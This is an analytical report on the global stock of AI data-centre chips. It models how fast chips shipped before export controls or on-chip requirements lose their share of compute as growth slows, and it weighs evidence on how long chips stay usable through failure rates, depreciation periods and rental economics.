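# Slowing growth in AI compute and the share held by chips shipped before controls

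## What is the installed stock of AI chips, and what does a chip control cover?

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation, along with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading chips. Having so few suppliers makes chips an obvious place for governments to apply controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Another approach would attach conditions to every new chip, whoever buys it. Both approaches cover new chips but not those customers already have, so their effect depends on how much of the world's computing power the older chips supply.

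The installed stock is every AI chip delivered so far and not yet retired. Shipments are the chips added to the stock in a given period. For comparison, a law that requires airbags in new cars does not affect cars already on the road, and the date by which most cars have airbags depends on how many new cars people buy each year and how many old ones they scrap. New AI chips have so far come to make up most of the stock very quickly, because each year's shipments have been much larger than the previous year's.

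### Two units for one stock

The fullest public count of AI chips is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. It measures compute, the computing power available for AI, in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The peak speeds come from chip specifications, but real performance also depends on factors such as memory and software. Two clusters with the same H100e can therefore do different amounts of work in the same time.

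The other unit is the gigawatt of electricity. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated maximum power draw, then by 2.5 to allow for the data centre's servers, networking and cooling. On that basis, all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at the same time, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone account for about 12 GW of that. Two estimates in gigawatts are comparable only if both cover the chips alone or both cover the whole data centre.

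Dividing rated power by H100e, both from Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales, gives the power that each type of chip needs to supply one H100's worth of compute:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.15 | 400 | 2,670 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 475 |
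| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 555 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | 410 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 910 |

Newer chips usually do more computation per watt, although the B300 does slightly less than the earlier B200. Epoch AI puts the average gain for leading chips at about 40% a year. As better chips are added, the stock therefore grows faster in H100e than in gigawatts. OpenAI is a useful example because it has disclosed its power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while the same fleet measured in H100e quadrupled each year.

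The same gap appears worldwide. The quarterly table adds up to a stock of just under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024, with a rated chip power of about 5.4 GW. A year later the totals were about 20 million H100e and 12 GW, so the stock grew almost threefold in H100e and about 2.2 times in power. The choice of unit matters for controls because it changes the share that old chips hold. At the end of 2025, chips delivered before that year accounted for about a third of the stock's H100e and about 45% of its power.

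China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives China about 5% of the total in H100e and about 11% in gigawatts, and attributes the difference to less efficient Chinese hardware. Judging by the sales table, that is only part of the reason. Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market and Huawei's Ascend chips together come to about 1.1 million H100e and 1.4 GW of rated power by the end of 2025, roughly matching both percentages. About 1.5 million of these chips are H20s, which supply only a fifth of the H100e but over 40% of the power. They account for more than half of the gap between the two shares, yet the H20 is an American chip, which Nvidia stripped of most of its peak speed to comply with American export rules.

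### How large the stock is and how fast it grows

When Epoch AI launched its count in January 2026, it put the total at more than 15 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a fuller figure of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Shipments in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024.

Published growth rates for AI compute do not all measure the same thing. The most quoted is a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presents it as the growth of total computing capacity, but it is a growth rate of shipments, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter. It also averages over uneven growth. Quarterly shipments grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Epoch AI notes, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. Since 2024 they have grown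 by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Some signs point to a further slowdown within that later period, but they are not statistically significant and may come from a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

Shipments in 2025 came to roughly 13 million H100e. If 2026 shipments are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million and bring the stock to a little above 50 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but other evidence fits it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about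 as much as all the designers in the database shipped in the last quarter of 2024.

H100e may overstate how much old chips contribute. Li's headline figure is that capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 over the same year, on an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. If old chips gained no capacity in that time, the stock from a year earlier would make up about 38% of today's 8-bit compute but only about 22% of the capacity for agents.

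### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI has to estimate most of these figures because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from AI hardware by an estimated average price for each type of chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks the result against a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were reasonably close, at 4.3 million and 2.5 million, and Nvidia is the best-documented case. For Google, Epoch AI works from what Google pays its chip partner Broadcom, and for Huawei it relies on outside analysts.

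The top of most of the 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, and revisions can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a new model of Google's production raised the estimate of the TPUs' compute by 36% in January 2026, and a disclosure from Amazon led Epoch AI to cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. Errors in the timing of sales would change the share held by old chips, but an error of the same proportion in every year would not. The TPU revision was a change in timing, since it came from assuming that Google moved to newer chips sooner.

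Epoch AI's data leave out Nvidia chips from before 2022 and several other companies' chips from before 2024. This hardly matters now that the stock is so much larger. The data also leave out smaller lines, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, and the in-house chips of Microsoft and Meta.

Two other omissions affect the estimated share held by old chips, in opposite directions. First, Epoch AI adds up all chips sold since its series began without subtracting retired ones, which makes the old chips' share look too high. Epoch AI reasons that growth makes the losses small. That simplification is safe while shipments multiply every year. It becomes less safe if growth slows, and the size of the error then depends on how long chips stay usable.

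Sales figures understate older chips' share of the compute in use, because new chips are delivered before they start running. Epoch AI counts a chip when the seller delivers it, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may wait weeks or months before it runs. The market is growing so fast that this delay makes a large difference. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. Chips delivered before 2025 would then have supplied between 43% and 58% of the compute running at the end of that year, compared with about a third of the compute sold.

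### Two kinds of control

One kind of control restricts who may receive chips. The main example is the US export rules, which have covered advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The US government tightened them in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. The other kind attaches a requirement to the chip itself, wherever it goes. The owner might have to register the chip with an authority or let someone check its location from time to time. Or the maker might have to build in an on-chip mechanism, a feature that lets others verify or limit how the owner uses the chip.

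Pre-control chips are those delivered before a given control took effect. For a rule that restricts who can receive chips, the relevant ones are those already held by buyers it would now exclude. Nvidia sold China about 240,000 A800s and H800s, versions of its A100 and H100 adapted to the first export rules, before the 2023 rules stopped those sales. Their combined computing power was about 155,000 H100e. Nvidia then sold 1.5 million H20s, which complied with the 2023 rules. Most reached customers before the April 2025 restriction, so they count as pre-control chips under that restriction.

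The ownership figures behind China's 5% share exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share, measured in H100e, to nearly 9%. Unlike chips shipped before controls, these chips were covered by the rules when Nvidia sold them. They reached China because enforcement failed, and faster turnover of the stock would not fix that.

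For a requirement on new chips, the pre-control group is far larger because it includes every chip in the world delivered before the start date. If such a requirement had begun on 1 January 2026, that group would have been the entire stock of 20 million H100e, about 18 times what Chinese companies owned through legal channels. A rule that applied at installation instead of delivery would have covered the 4 to 8 million H100e that owners had received but not yet switched on. Lawmakers could also extend a registration requirement to older chips, but nobody can add a new circuit to a chip that has left the factory.

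A control on new shipments covers a growing share of the stock's compute as new chips are added. That share has grown quickly in recent years, and chips delivered before 2024 supplied only about 8% of the stock's H100e by the end of 2025. In such a market, a government that could wait two years could almost ignore the chips its control had missed. This depends on shipments continuing to multiply. If factories, power supplies or investors cannot keep up late in the 2020s, each year's new chips will add proportionally less to a much larger stock, and the pre-control share (the fraction of the stock's compute that pre-control chips supply) will fall more slowly. The question is how much more slowly, and whether the difference would change when governments should act and which chips they should try to cover.

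## How does the growth rate set the share held by older chips?

When a control on new shipments takes effect, pre-control chips make up all of the installed stock. If owners retire none of them, those chips keep supplying the same amount of compute while the total grows. When the total grows by a factor of G each year, the pre-control share after T years is 1/G^T. For example, if a stock of 20 million H100e tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach 180 million H100e, and the original 20 million would supply a ninth of it.

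Epoch AI used the same formula in an earlier estimate of Nvidia's total compute to check how much error could come from counting resold chips twice. Nvidia's total was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, so if owners resold their chips after three years, second-hand chips would probably make up less than 1/2.3^3 of the total, or about a twelfth.

| Yearly growth factor of the stock (G) | Share after 1 year | Share after 3 years | Share after 5 years | Time for the share to halve | Time for the share to reach 10% |
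|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5 | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 2.2 | 45% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.25 | 80% | 51% | 33% | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |

The factor of 3.3 is the shipment trend since 2022, and 2.5 is the trend since 2024. The factor of 2.2 is the growth of the stock's rated power in 2025, and 1.25 represents a slow market. In every row, the pre-control share halves in the time the stock takes to double.

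When the stock of AI compute grows fast, the exact growth rate has little effect on the share held by pre-control chips. Across the 90% range for the trend of 3.3x a year, that share is between 1.5% and 5.1% after three years. When growth is slow, a much smaller error in the growth rate changes the share more. Pre-control chips make up 51% of the stock after three years if it grows by 25% a year, but 30% if it grows by 50% a year.

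The share also depends on the unit used to measure it, and the effect of that choice grows over time. If the growth rates Li found for 8-bit compute and agent capacity both held for three years, and pre-control chips got no better at running agents, those chips would supply 5.7% of the compute and 1.0% of the agent capacity.

The method works even if growth is uneven, because the yearly growth factors multiply. According to Epoch AI's sales data, the stock grew about 4.4 times in 2024 and 2.9 times in 2025. Chips delivered before 2024 therefore made up 1/(4.4 × 2.9) of the stock at the end of 2025, or the 8% given earlier. Even if the chips missing from the early data had doubled the stock at the end of 2023, an extreme assumption, the share two years later would have been only 15%.

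### When the last two years of shipments dominate

Epoch AI justifies starting its data in 2022 partly by noting that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock "even if chips had infinite lifetimes". This holds only if the stock grows fast enough. At an annual growth factor of G, chips more than two years old make up 1/G^2 of the stock. The last two years of shipments therefore make up 91% at a growth factor of 3.3 and 79% at 2.2, but only 36% at 1.25. They make up more than half only if the stock grows by more than about 41% a year. At 25% growth a year, it takes almost eleven years of shipments to make up 91% of the stock.

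Whole generations of chips lose their share more slowly than this, because makers keep selling each design for years after launch. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, supplied 87% of Nvidia's total compute at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. But Ampere chips had been entering data centres since 2020, and their share rose for more than two years before it began to fall. With Nvidia's total compute growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, a generation typically drops below half of the total about four years after its introduction.

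If a control applied to every chip delivered after a certain date, the share held by pre-control chips would drop below half in ten months at the same growth rate. A requirement that covered only new designs, and let makers keep selling the old ones, would be closer to the four-year timetable.

### Slower growth and flat shipments

A forecast that growth will slow to 25% a year could refer to the stock or to shipments, and the two give very different results. If shipments grow at a steady rate for long enough, such as a factor of 3.3 a year, the stock, which is their running total, grows at the same rate. When shipment growth changes, the stock's growth rate lags behind, which is why the stock tripled in 2025 although shipments grew only by a factor of 2.7.

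If a stock of chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, the latest year's shipments make up 1 − 1/3.3 of the total, or 70%. If that stock is 100 units and factories keep shipping the same number each year, they add 70 units a year, and the pre-control share after T years is 1/(1 + 0.7T). If the stock grew by 25% in the next year instead, factories would ship only 25 units, a fall of almost two thirds. The bottom row of the first table therefore applies either to a market that settled into slow growth long ago or to one in which shipments have collapsed.

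| What happens after the control begins | Share after 1 year | Share after 3 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock keeps growing 3.3 times a year | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Shipments grow by 25% a year from their last level | 53% | 23% | 12% |
| Shipments stay at their last yearly level | 59% | 32% | 22% |
| The stock grows by 25% a year | 80% | 51% | 33% |

At first, flat shipments after a boom dilute old chips faster than steady 25% annual growth in the stock would, because the stock is still small relative to annual shipments. The stock grows by 70% in the first year, then by 41%, 29%, 23% and 18% as the same shipments are added to a larger total. Pre-control chips fall to half the stock after 1.4 years and to a quarter after 4.3, but take ten years to reach an eighth. After almost nine years, steady 25% growth would leave them with a smaller share than flat shipments.

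The share held by older chips also depends on the level at which shipments freeze. In a stock growing 3.3 times a year, shipments at the end of the year run at about 1.7 times the year's average. If factories hold that closing rate, the share is 46% after one year, 22% after three and 14% after five, well below the shares if they repeat the whole year's total each year. A forecaster has to say whether shipments will stay flat at the closing rate or at the year's average.

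The real stock is close to this example: shipments in 2025 made up about 65% of the year-end total.

### Retirement and the shipments-to-stock ratio

So far every chip has lasted forever. To add retirement, let S be the stock, a the compute shipped per year, and d the retirement rate, which for now is the same for chips of every age. Let P be the compute of the pre-control chips still in service. The rate at which their share falls then follows in three steps:

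1. Owners retire pre-control chips at the rate d and can buy no more of them, so P shrinks at the rate d.
2. The stock gains a and loses d × S each year, so it grows at the rate a/S − d. This is its net growth rate, g.
3. The share is P/S, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. The result is −d − (a/S − d), which equals −a/S.

Retirement cancels out because it removes the same proportion of old and new chips, leaving only the ratio of shipments to stock, a/S. Since g = a/S − d, this ratio equals net growth plus retirement, g + d. These are continuous rates, so g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, G. A stock that multiplies by 3.3 a year has a g of 1.19, and one that multiplies by 1.25 has a g of 0.22.

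If no chip retires in the year it arrives, the pre-control share falls each year by the fraction of the year-end stock that arrived during that year. For example, if owners start the year with 100 units, all pre-control, then retire 10 and add 35, they end it with 125. The new chips make up 28% of that stock, so the pre-control share falls by 28%, from 100% to 72%.

Without retirement, a stock that grew from 100 to 125 units would leave pre-control chips with 80% of the total. If owners retire 10 of the older units, that share falls to 72%, mainly because reaching 125 then takes 35 units of new chips instead of 25. If factories could ship only 25 units and owners still retired 10, the stock would end the year at 115 and pre-control chips would hold 78% of it. Retirement therefore helps a control a lot if buyers replace what they scrap, but very little if supply limits how much they can buy.

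The pre-control share falls even when the total stock has stopped growing. If owners retire 10% of the stock each year and buy just enough to replace it, the pre-control share is 90% after one year, 73% after three and 59% after five.

Retirement matters less when the stock grows faster. At an annual growth factor of 3.3, retiring 10% of older chips a year lowers their share after one year from 30% to 27%. At a growth factor of 1.25, the same retirement rate lowers their share after five years from 33% to 19%.

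Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia assumed that chips last five years on average, with a spread of about a year and a half either way. When Epoch AI changed the average to three or nine years, the growth rate stayed at 2.3 times a year, but the estimated total varied between 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 operations per second.

This result is expected mathematically, because in steady growth a shorter chip lifetime reduces the stock by a constant proportion and leaves its growth rate unchanged. The test therefore gives little reason to think that lifetimes would be unimportant after a slowdown.

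### If the oldest chips go first

Assuming that chips of every age retire at the same rate simplifies the algebra, but owners have more reason to scrap an old chip than a new one. If they always retire the oldest chips first, they will retire all the pre-control chips before any newer ones. A later section covers how soon owners actually retire old chips.

Take again a stock that grows by 25% a year after owners retire 10% of it:

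| Which chips owners retire | Share after 1 year | Share after 3 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same proportion at every age | 72% | 37% | 19% |
| The oldest first | 72% | 32% | 6% |

In the first year the order of retirement makes no difference, since all the chips available to retire are pre-control chips. The gap then widens, and the last pre-control chip is gone by the end of the sixth year. When the pre-control share is p, it falls at the rate a/S + d(1/p − 1). The second term is zero at the start, d when pre-control chips are half the stock, and three times d when they are a quarter, because the same total of retirements comes from a shrinking group.

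That example assumed a constant retirement rate. If each chip instead runs for a fixed number of years, the retirement rate depends on past growth. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years, so each year's retirements equal the shipments of five years before. If shipments have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year for many years, retirements equal 0.3% of current shipments. If the factor is 1.25, they equal 33%, so a third of new chips replace old ones.

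If growth of 3.3 times a year ends and shipments go flat on the day the control begins, 70% of the stock's compute on that day is in chips less than a year old, 21% is in chips between one and two years old, and 9% is in older chips. The oldest group retires over the first three years, the middle group in the fourth year, and the newest in the fifth. The pre-control share is about 30% after three years and 20% after four, and then drops to zero within a year. A model that assumes the same retirement rate for chips of every age would miss that drop. Real lifetimes vary, so the drop would be spread over several years.

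### The average age of the stock

If growth is steady and the retirement rate is the same at every age, the average age of the stock, weighted by compute, is 1/(g + d), the inverse of the shipments-to-stock ratio. Without retirement, the average age is 0.84 years at a growth factor of 3.3 and 4.5 years at 1.25. Retiring chips at a rate of 10% a year would lower these to about 0.77 and 3.1 years.

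The first of these figures is easy to check against sales. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's quarterly table gives an average chip age of about 0.8 years at the end of September 2025, counting each quarter's chips from the middle of the quarter.

If growth slowed suddenly, the average age of the stock would take years to reach its new level, because a boom leaves behind almost no old chips and each chip ages only one year per year. New chips pull the average down in proportion to the ratio of annual shipments to stock, a/S. An average age of A therefore changes by 1 − A × a/S per year, and it stops changing when A equals S/a.

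Suppose a stock of chips has been growing 3.3 times a year, its growth drops at once to 1.25 times a year, and no chips are retired. The stock's average age rises from 0.84 years to 1.6 after one year, 2.6 after three, 3.3 after five and 4.1 after ten. It approaches 4.5 years, the average age of a stock that has always grown 1.25 times a year. The remaining gap shrinks by 20% a year, the same rate at which the share of chips from before the slowdown falls, because those chips make the stock younger than its new growth rate implies.

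The mathematics comes from demography, where it is now called stable population theory. Leonhard Euler worked out a special case in 1760, and Alfred Lotka developed a continuous version in 1911. The theory's central result is that a population with constant birth and death rates at each age settles into a fixed mix of ages. The proportion of people aged x is b × e^(−rx) × l(x), where b is the number of births per person per year, r is the growth rate and l(x) is the fraction of people who survive to age x.

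For chips, b becomes a/S and r becomes g. If chips are retired at the same rate d at every age, l(x) is e^(−dx) and their average age is 1/(g + d). The pre-control share corresponds to the share of a population born before a given date. If death rates were the same at all ages, that share would fall at the birth rate. In real populations older people die at higher rates, so it falls faster, as the pre-control share does when the oldest chips are retired first.

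Demographers also study the lag after a change in growth, which they call population momentum. A population with many young people can keep growing for decades after birth rates fall, because the young still have children. Chips do not reproduce, but their losses are delayed in a similar way. A stock built up in a boom loses few chips to age in the first years after growth slows, and then loses many within a short period.

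## How long do AI chips stay usable?

An AI chip's lifetime can mean the years before it breaks, the years over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts, or the years during which it earns more than it costs to run. The last of these, the useful life, determines when most working chips leave the installed stock. People often confuse these meanings in public arguments, which is partly why estimates range from one year to nine.

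### How often chips fail

The clearest public record of broken chips comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s there over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults the chips could not repair. That is about 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. Six replacements are too few to show which model fails more often. If failures occur at random, the 95% range is roughly 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100 and 0.1% to 3% for the H100.

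Errors were far more common than replacements. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, about 13 per chip per year, but resetting the chip or restarting its server usually cleared them. When a row of memory is faulty, the chip switches to a spare row at the next reset. One such recovery on an H100 kept a server out of use for 19 hours, yet servers of both kinds were available more than 99% of the time. The H100s' memory may age less well. They have more memory than the A100s (96 GB against 40 GB) but not more spare rows, and the switch to a spare row failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s.

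These replacement rates leave out the start and end of a chip's life. Before Delta went into regular service, staff tested it heavily and replaced faulty hardware. Errors were almost ten times as frequent then as they were later. The error rate showed no clear trend after that, but two and a half years is probably too short to see parts wear out. Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average, and they were busy only 51% (A100) or 41% (H100) of the time. Harder use may matter less than expected, since *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilisation in A100s across three clusters. However, that result covers only memory errors, and Delta's four broken A100s had failed to start.

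Press reports have also cited a much higher failure rate of 9% a year, which one report on SpaceDaily attributes to Meta. The figure is based on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, which describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s with 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory placed beside the processor) caused another 72. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains that the 9% comes from extending those 220 interruptions to a full year, which would give about 1,490, or nine for every hundred chips.

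A chip could interrupt the job without failing permanently, though. All 16,384 chips worked in step, so a fault in one could force the whole job to restart even if a reset then fixed it. Software handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta may still have had to replace some of the faulty chips later, so the count gives only a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Counting Delta's A100 errors the same way would give a "failure rate" of over 1,300% a year, but staff there replaced only 0.36% of the chips. Even if 9% of chips did fail each year, three quarters would still work after three years.

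Some chips fail in large numbers. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 GPUs. By early 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 of them, or 45%, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues). Nvidia no longer made the part and there were not enough to replace every GPU, so the laboratory replaced the ones most likely to fail. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports three rounds of rework in the machine's life of nearly seven years.

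Titan's successor, Summit, ran 27,648 V100s for almost six years. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* reports that Oak Ridge postponed Summit's shutdown because staff thought researchers could still benefit from it. According to Zeoli, only 0.4% of Oak Ridge's V100s ever had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct. A few designs supply most of the world's compute, so a fault like Titan's could quickly remove a large part of it, but Delta's record shows no sign of such a fault in the A100 or H100.

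### What company accounts assume

When a company buys servers, it spreads their cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. A billion dollars of servers adds $333 million a year to expenses over three years, or $167 million a year over six. A longer period raises reported profit at first without changing the cash spent. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the periods from the companies' latest annual reports. These reports give periods for servers in general and do not list GPUs separately.

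| Company | Accounting life of servers (years) | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6, but 5 for some | From 5 to 6 in 2024; some back to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 | Most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 | None stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 | None stated |
| CoreWeave | 6 | From 5 to 6 in 2023 |

According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four. After later extending the period to six years, Amazon cut it back to five, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. It gave the faster pace of AI development as a reason. Meta lengthened its own period on the same day, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. Both companies know how their own servers have aged, so they probably disagree about how long servers will stay useful in the future.

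Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, argues that depreciation periods of five or six years are far too long for AI chips. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia now releases a new chip architecture roughly every year, which Burry argues makes old chips obsolete well before those periods end. He and another critic consider two or three years realistic, according to SpaceDaily.

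Nvidia replied that experience supports four to six years. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ma cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who say that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. According to Zeoli, the claim that heavily used chips last one to three years comes from a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Nvidia and Google both gain if investors believe that chips last a long time, so rental contracts, in which customers pay for old chips, are better evidence.

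Both sides can be partly right, because a chip's earnings shrink long before they disappear. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At 2026 rents, it would earn about $12,000 a year in its fourth through sixth years. Half of the six-year total came in the first two years, so spreading the cost evenly makes the early years look too profitable. But at $12,000 a year, the chip is still worth running. A shorter accounting period would lower a growing company's reported profits but wouldn't take any chips out of service.

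### When running a chip stops paying

An owner deciding whether to keep a chip can ignore its purchase price, because scrapping the chip will not recover that money. The owner gains by keeping it as long as u × R is greater than C, where R is the rent per hour, u is the fraction of hours the chip is rented, and C is the cost of keeping it running for an hour. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the same threshold: once electricity and cooling cost more than the chip's work can earn, the chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value.

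For an A100 in September 2026, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A100s rented for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, by Zeoli's figures.
2. Customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity on offer, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from a company that tracks prices for compute. At the lowest rent, the average chip therefore brought in $0.92 an hour.
3. The A100's rated 400 watts become 1 kilowatt after the allowance for servers, networking and cooling that Epoch AI uses. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs $0.10 an hour, twice Zeoli's own figure.
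4. Zeoli puts the fee for space in a data centre at $0.36 an hour, which brings the running cost to $0.46.

Before paying for staff and repairs, the owner keeps about $0.46 an hour, or $4,000 a year, at the lowest rent and about $8,400 a year at the highest. Electricity prices alone are unlikely to force an owner to retire an A100, since power would have to cost 56 cents per kilowatt-hour to eliminate the margin at the lowest rent. Falling rents are a greater threat, because a chip rented for 90% of hours breaks even at about $0.51 an hour, half of the lowest rent in September.

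Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and rents have since fallen by about 18% a year. At that pace, they would reach $0.51 between early 2030 and mid-2032, when the design would be ten to twelve years old.

In 2026, however, rents for old chips rose. Ornn found that the A100's spot price, the price for use without a long commitment, rose by 20% between 1 March and 1 September. Over the same period, providers listed 13% more A100 capacity and the rented share of it rose from 74% to 90%, which implies that customers rented about 37% more A100 capacity from the providers in Ornn's sample. The price of one-year H100 contracts also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, according to Zeoli.

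Some customers have committed to renting A100s for years. In August 2026, Mike Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, told investors that the company had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Consistent with that contract, Ornn estimates that a five-year A100 rental would cost 80% as much per hour as a one-month rental, compared with 44% to 60% for Hopper and Blackwell chips. These prices are analysts' estimates, not offers that a customer could accept.

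According to the cloud company WhiteFiber, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, because demand exceeded supply. Much of the 2026 evidence comes from this shortage, when customers took old chips partly because they could not get enough new ones. It shows that A100s can cover their costs at six years old, but not that they would do so in a glut. The technology writer Goedecke points out that owners short of electricity also have more reason to replace old chips, because a newer chip could do more work with the same power.

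The large clouds have already retired some older chip designs that still worked. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 in September 2025, after eight years, and both clouds had already dropped the K80 after about seven years.

Those ages are counted from each design's launch, and most individual chips were younger. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020 and still sold it in 2023, so the average A100 is perhaps one and a half to two years younger than its design. If other designs were sold over a similar period, a typical chip withdrawn seven to nine years after its design's launch would have been in service for about five to seven years. Large cloud companies may also resell the chips they withdraw, which would keep those chips in the world's installed stock.

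### What old chips can still do

A chip that earns enough to cover its running costs may still do less than its H100e figure implies, partly because of its memory. All of a language model's parameters normally have to fit in the chips' memory, along with working data for each user. A model that takes up 120 GB fits on one H200, which has 141 GB, but needs at least four of Delta's 40 GB A100s, which must exchange data at every step of the calculation.

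Older chips exchange data with each other more slowly. The H100 introduced NVLink 4.0, a faster version of the direct connection between Nvidia's chips, according to the circuit-board maker NextPCB. These connections also link more chips than before. Delta's A100 servers contain four or eight chips each, whereas most Blackwell chips go into racks that join 72, according to Epoch AI. When a job needs more A100s than one server holds, its data has to cross the slower network between servers.

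The A100 also lacks some number formats. H100e compares 8-bit speeds, but the A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers. The H100 added support for FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with fractions, and developers use it to train and run models. Unless a developer converts the model to whole numbers, an A100 has to use 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed and reduces the chip from 0.32 H100e to about 0.16. Blackwell chips widen the gap because they can also use 4-bit numbers, at about twice their 8-bit speed. A B200 is eight times as fast as an A100 when both use 8-bit numbers, but about 32 times as fast when the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the A100 uses 16-bit ones.

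Nvidia eventually stops updating its software for each generation of chips. In August 2025, it dropped the V100's generation, launched eight years earlier, from new versions of CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs. Older versions of CUDA still run on those chips, but developers write new tools for newer versions. If Nvidia dropped the A100's generation at the same age, support would end around 2028, before CoreWeave's contract ends.

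Developers of the largest models are the first to switch to newer chips. Epoch AI studied how long chip designs are used in frontier training (the training of the most advanced models of the day). It assumed that the A100 and Google's TPU v4 had already done their last frontier run, because more than seven months had passed since each chip's most recent one, longer than 95% of the gaps between runs in its data.

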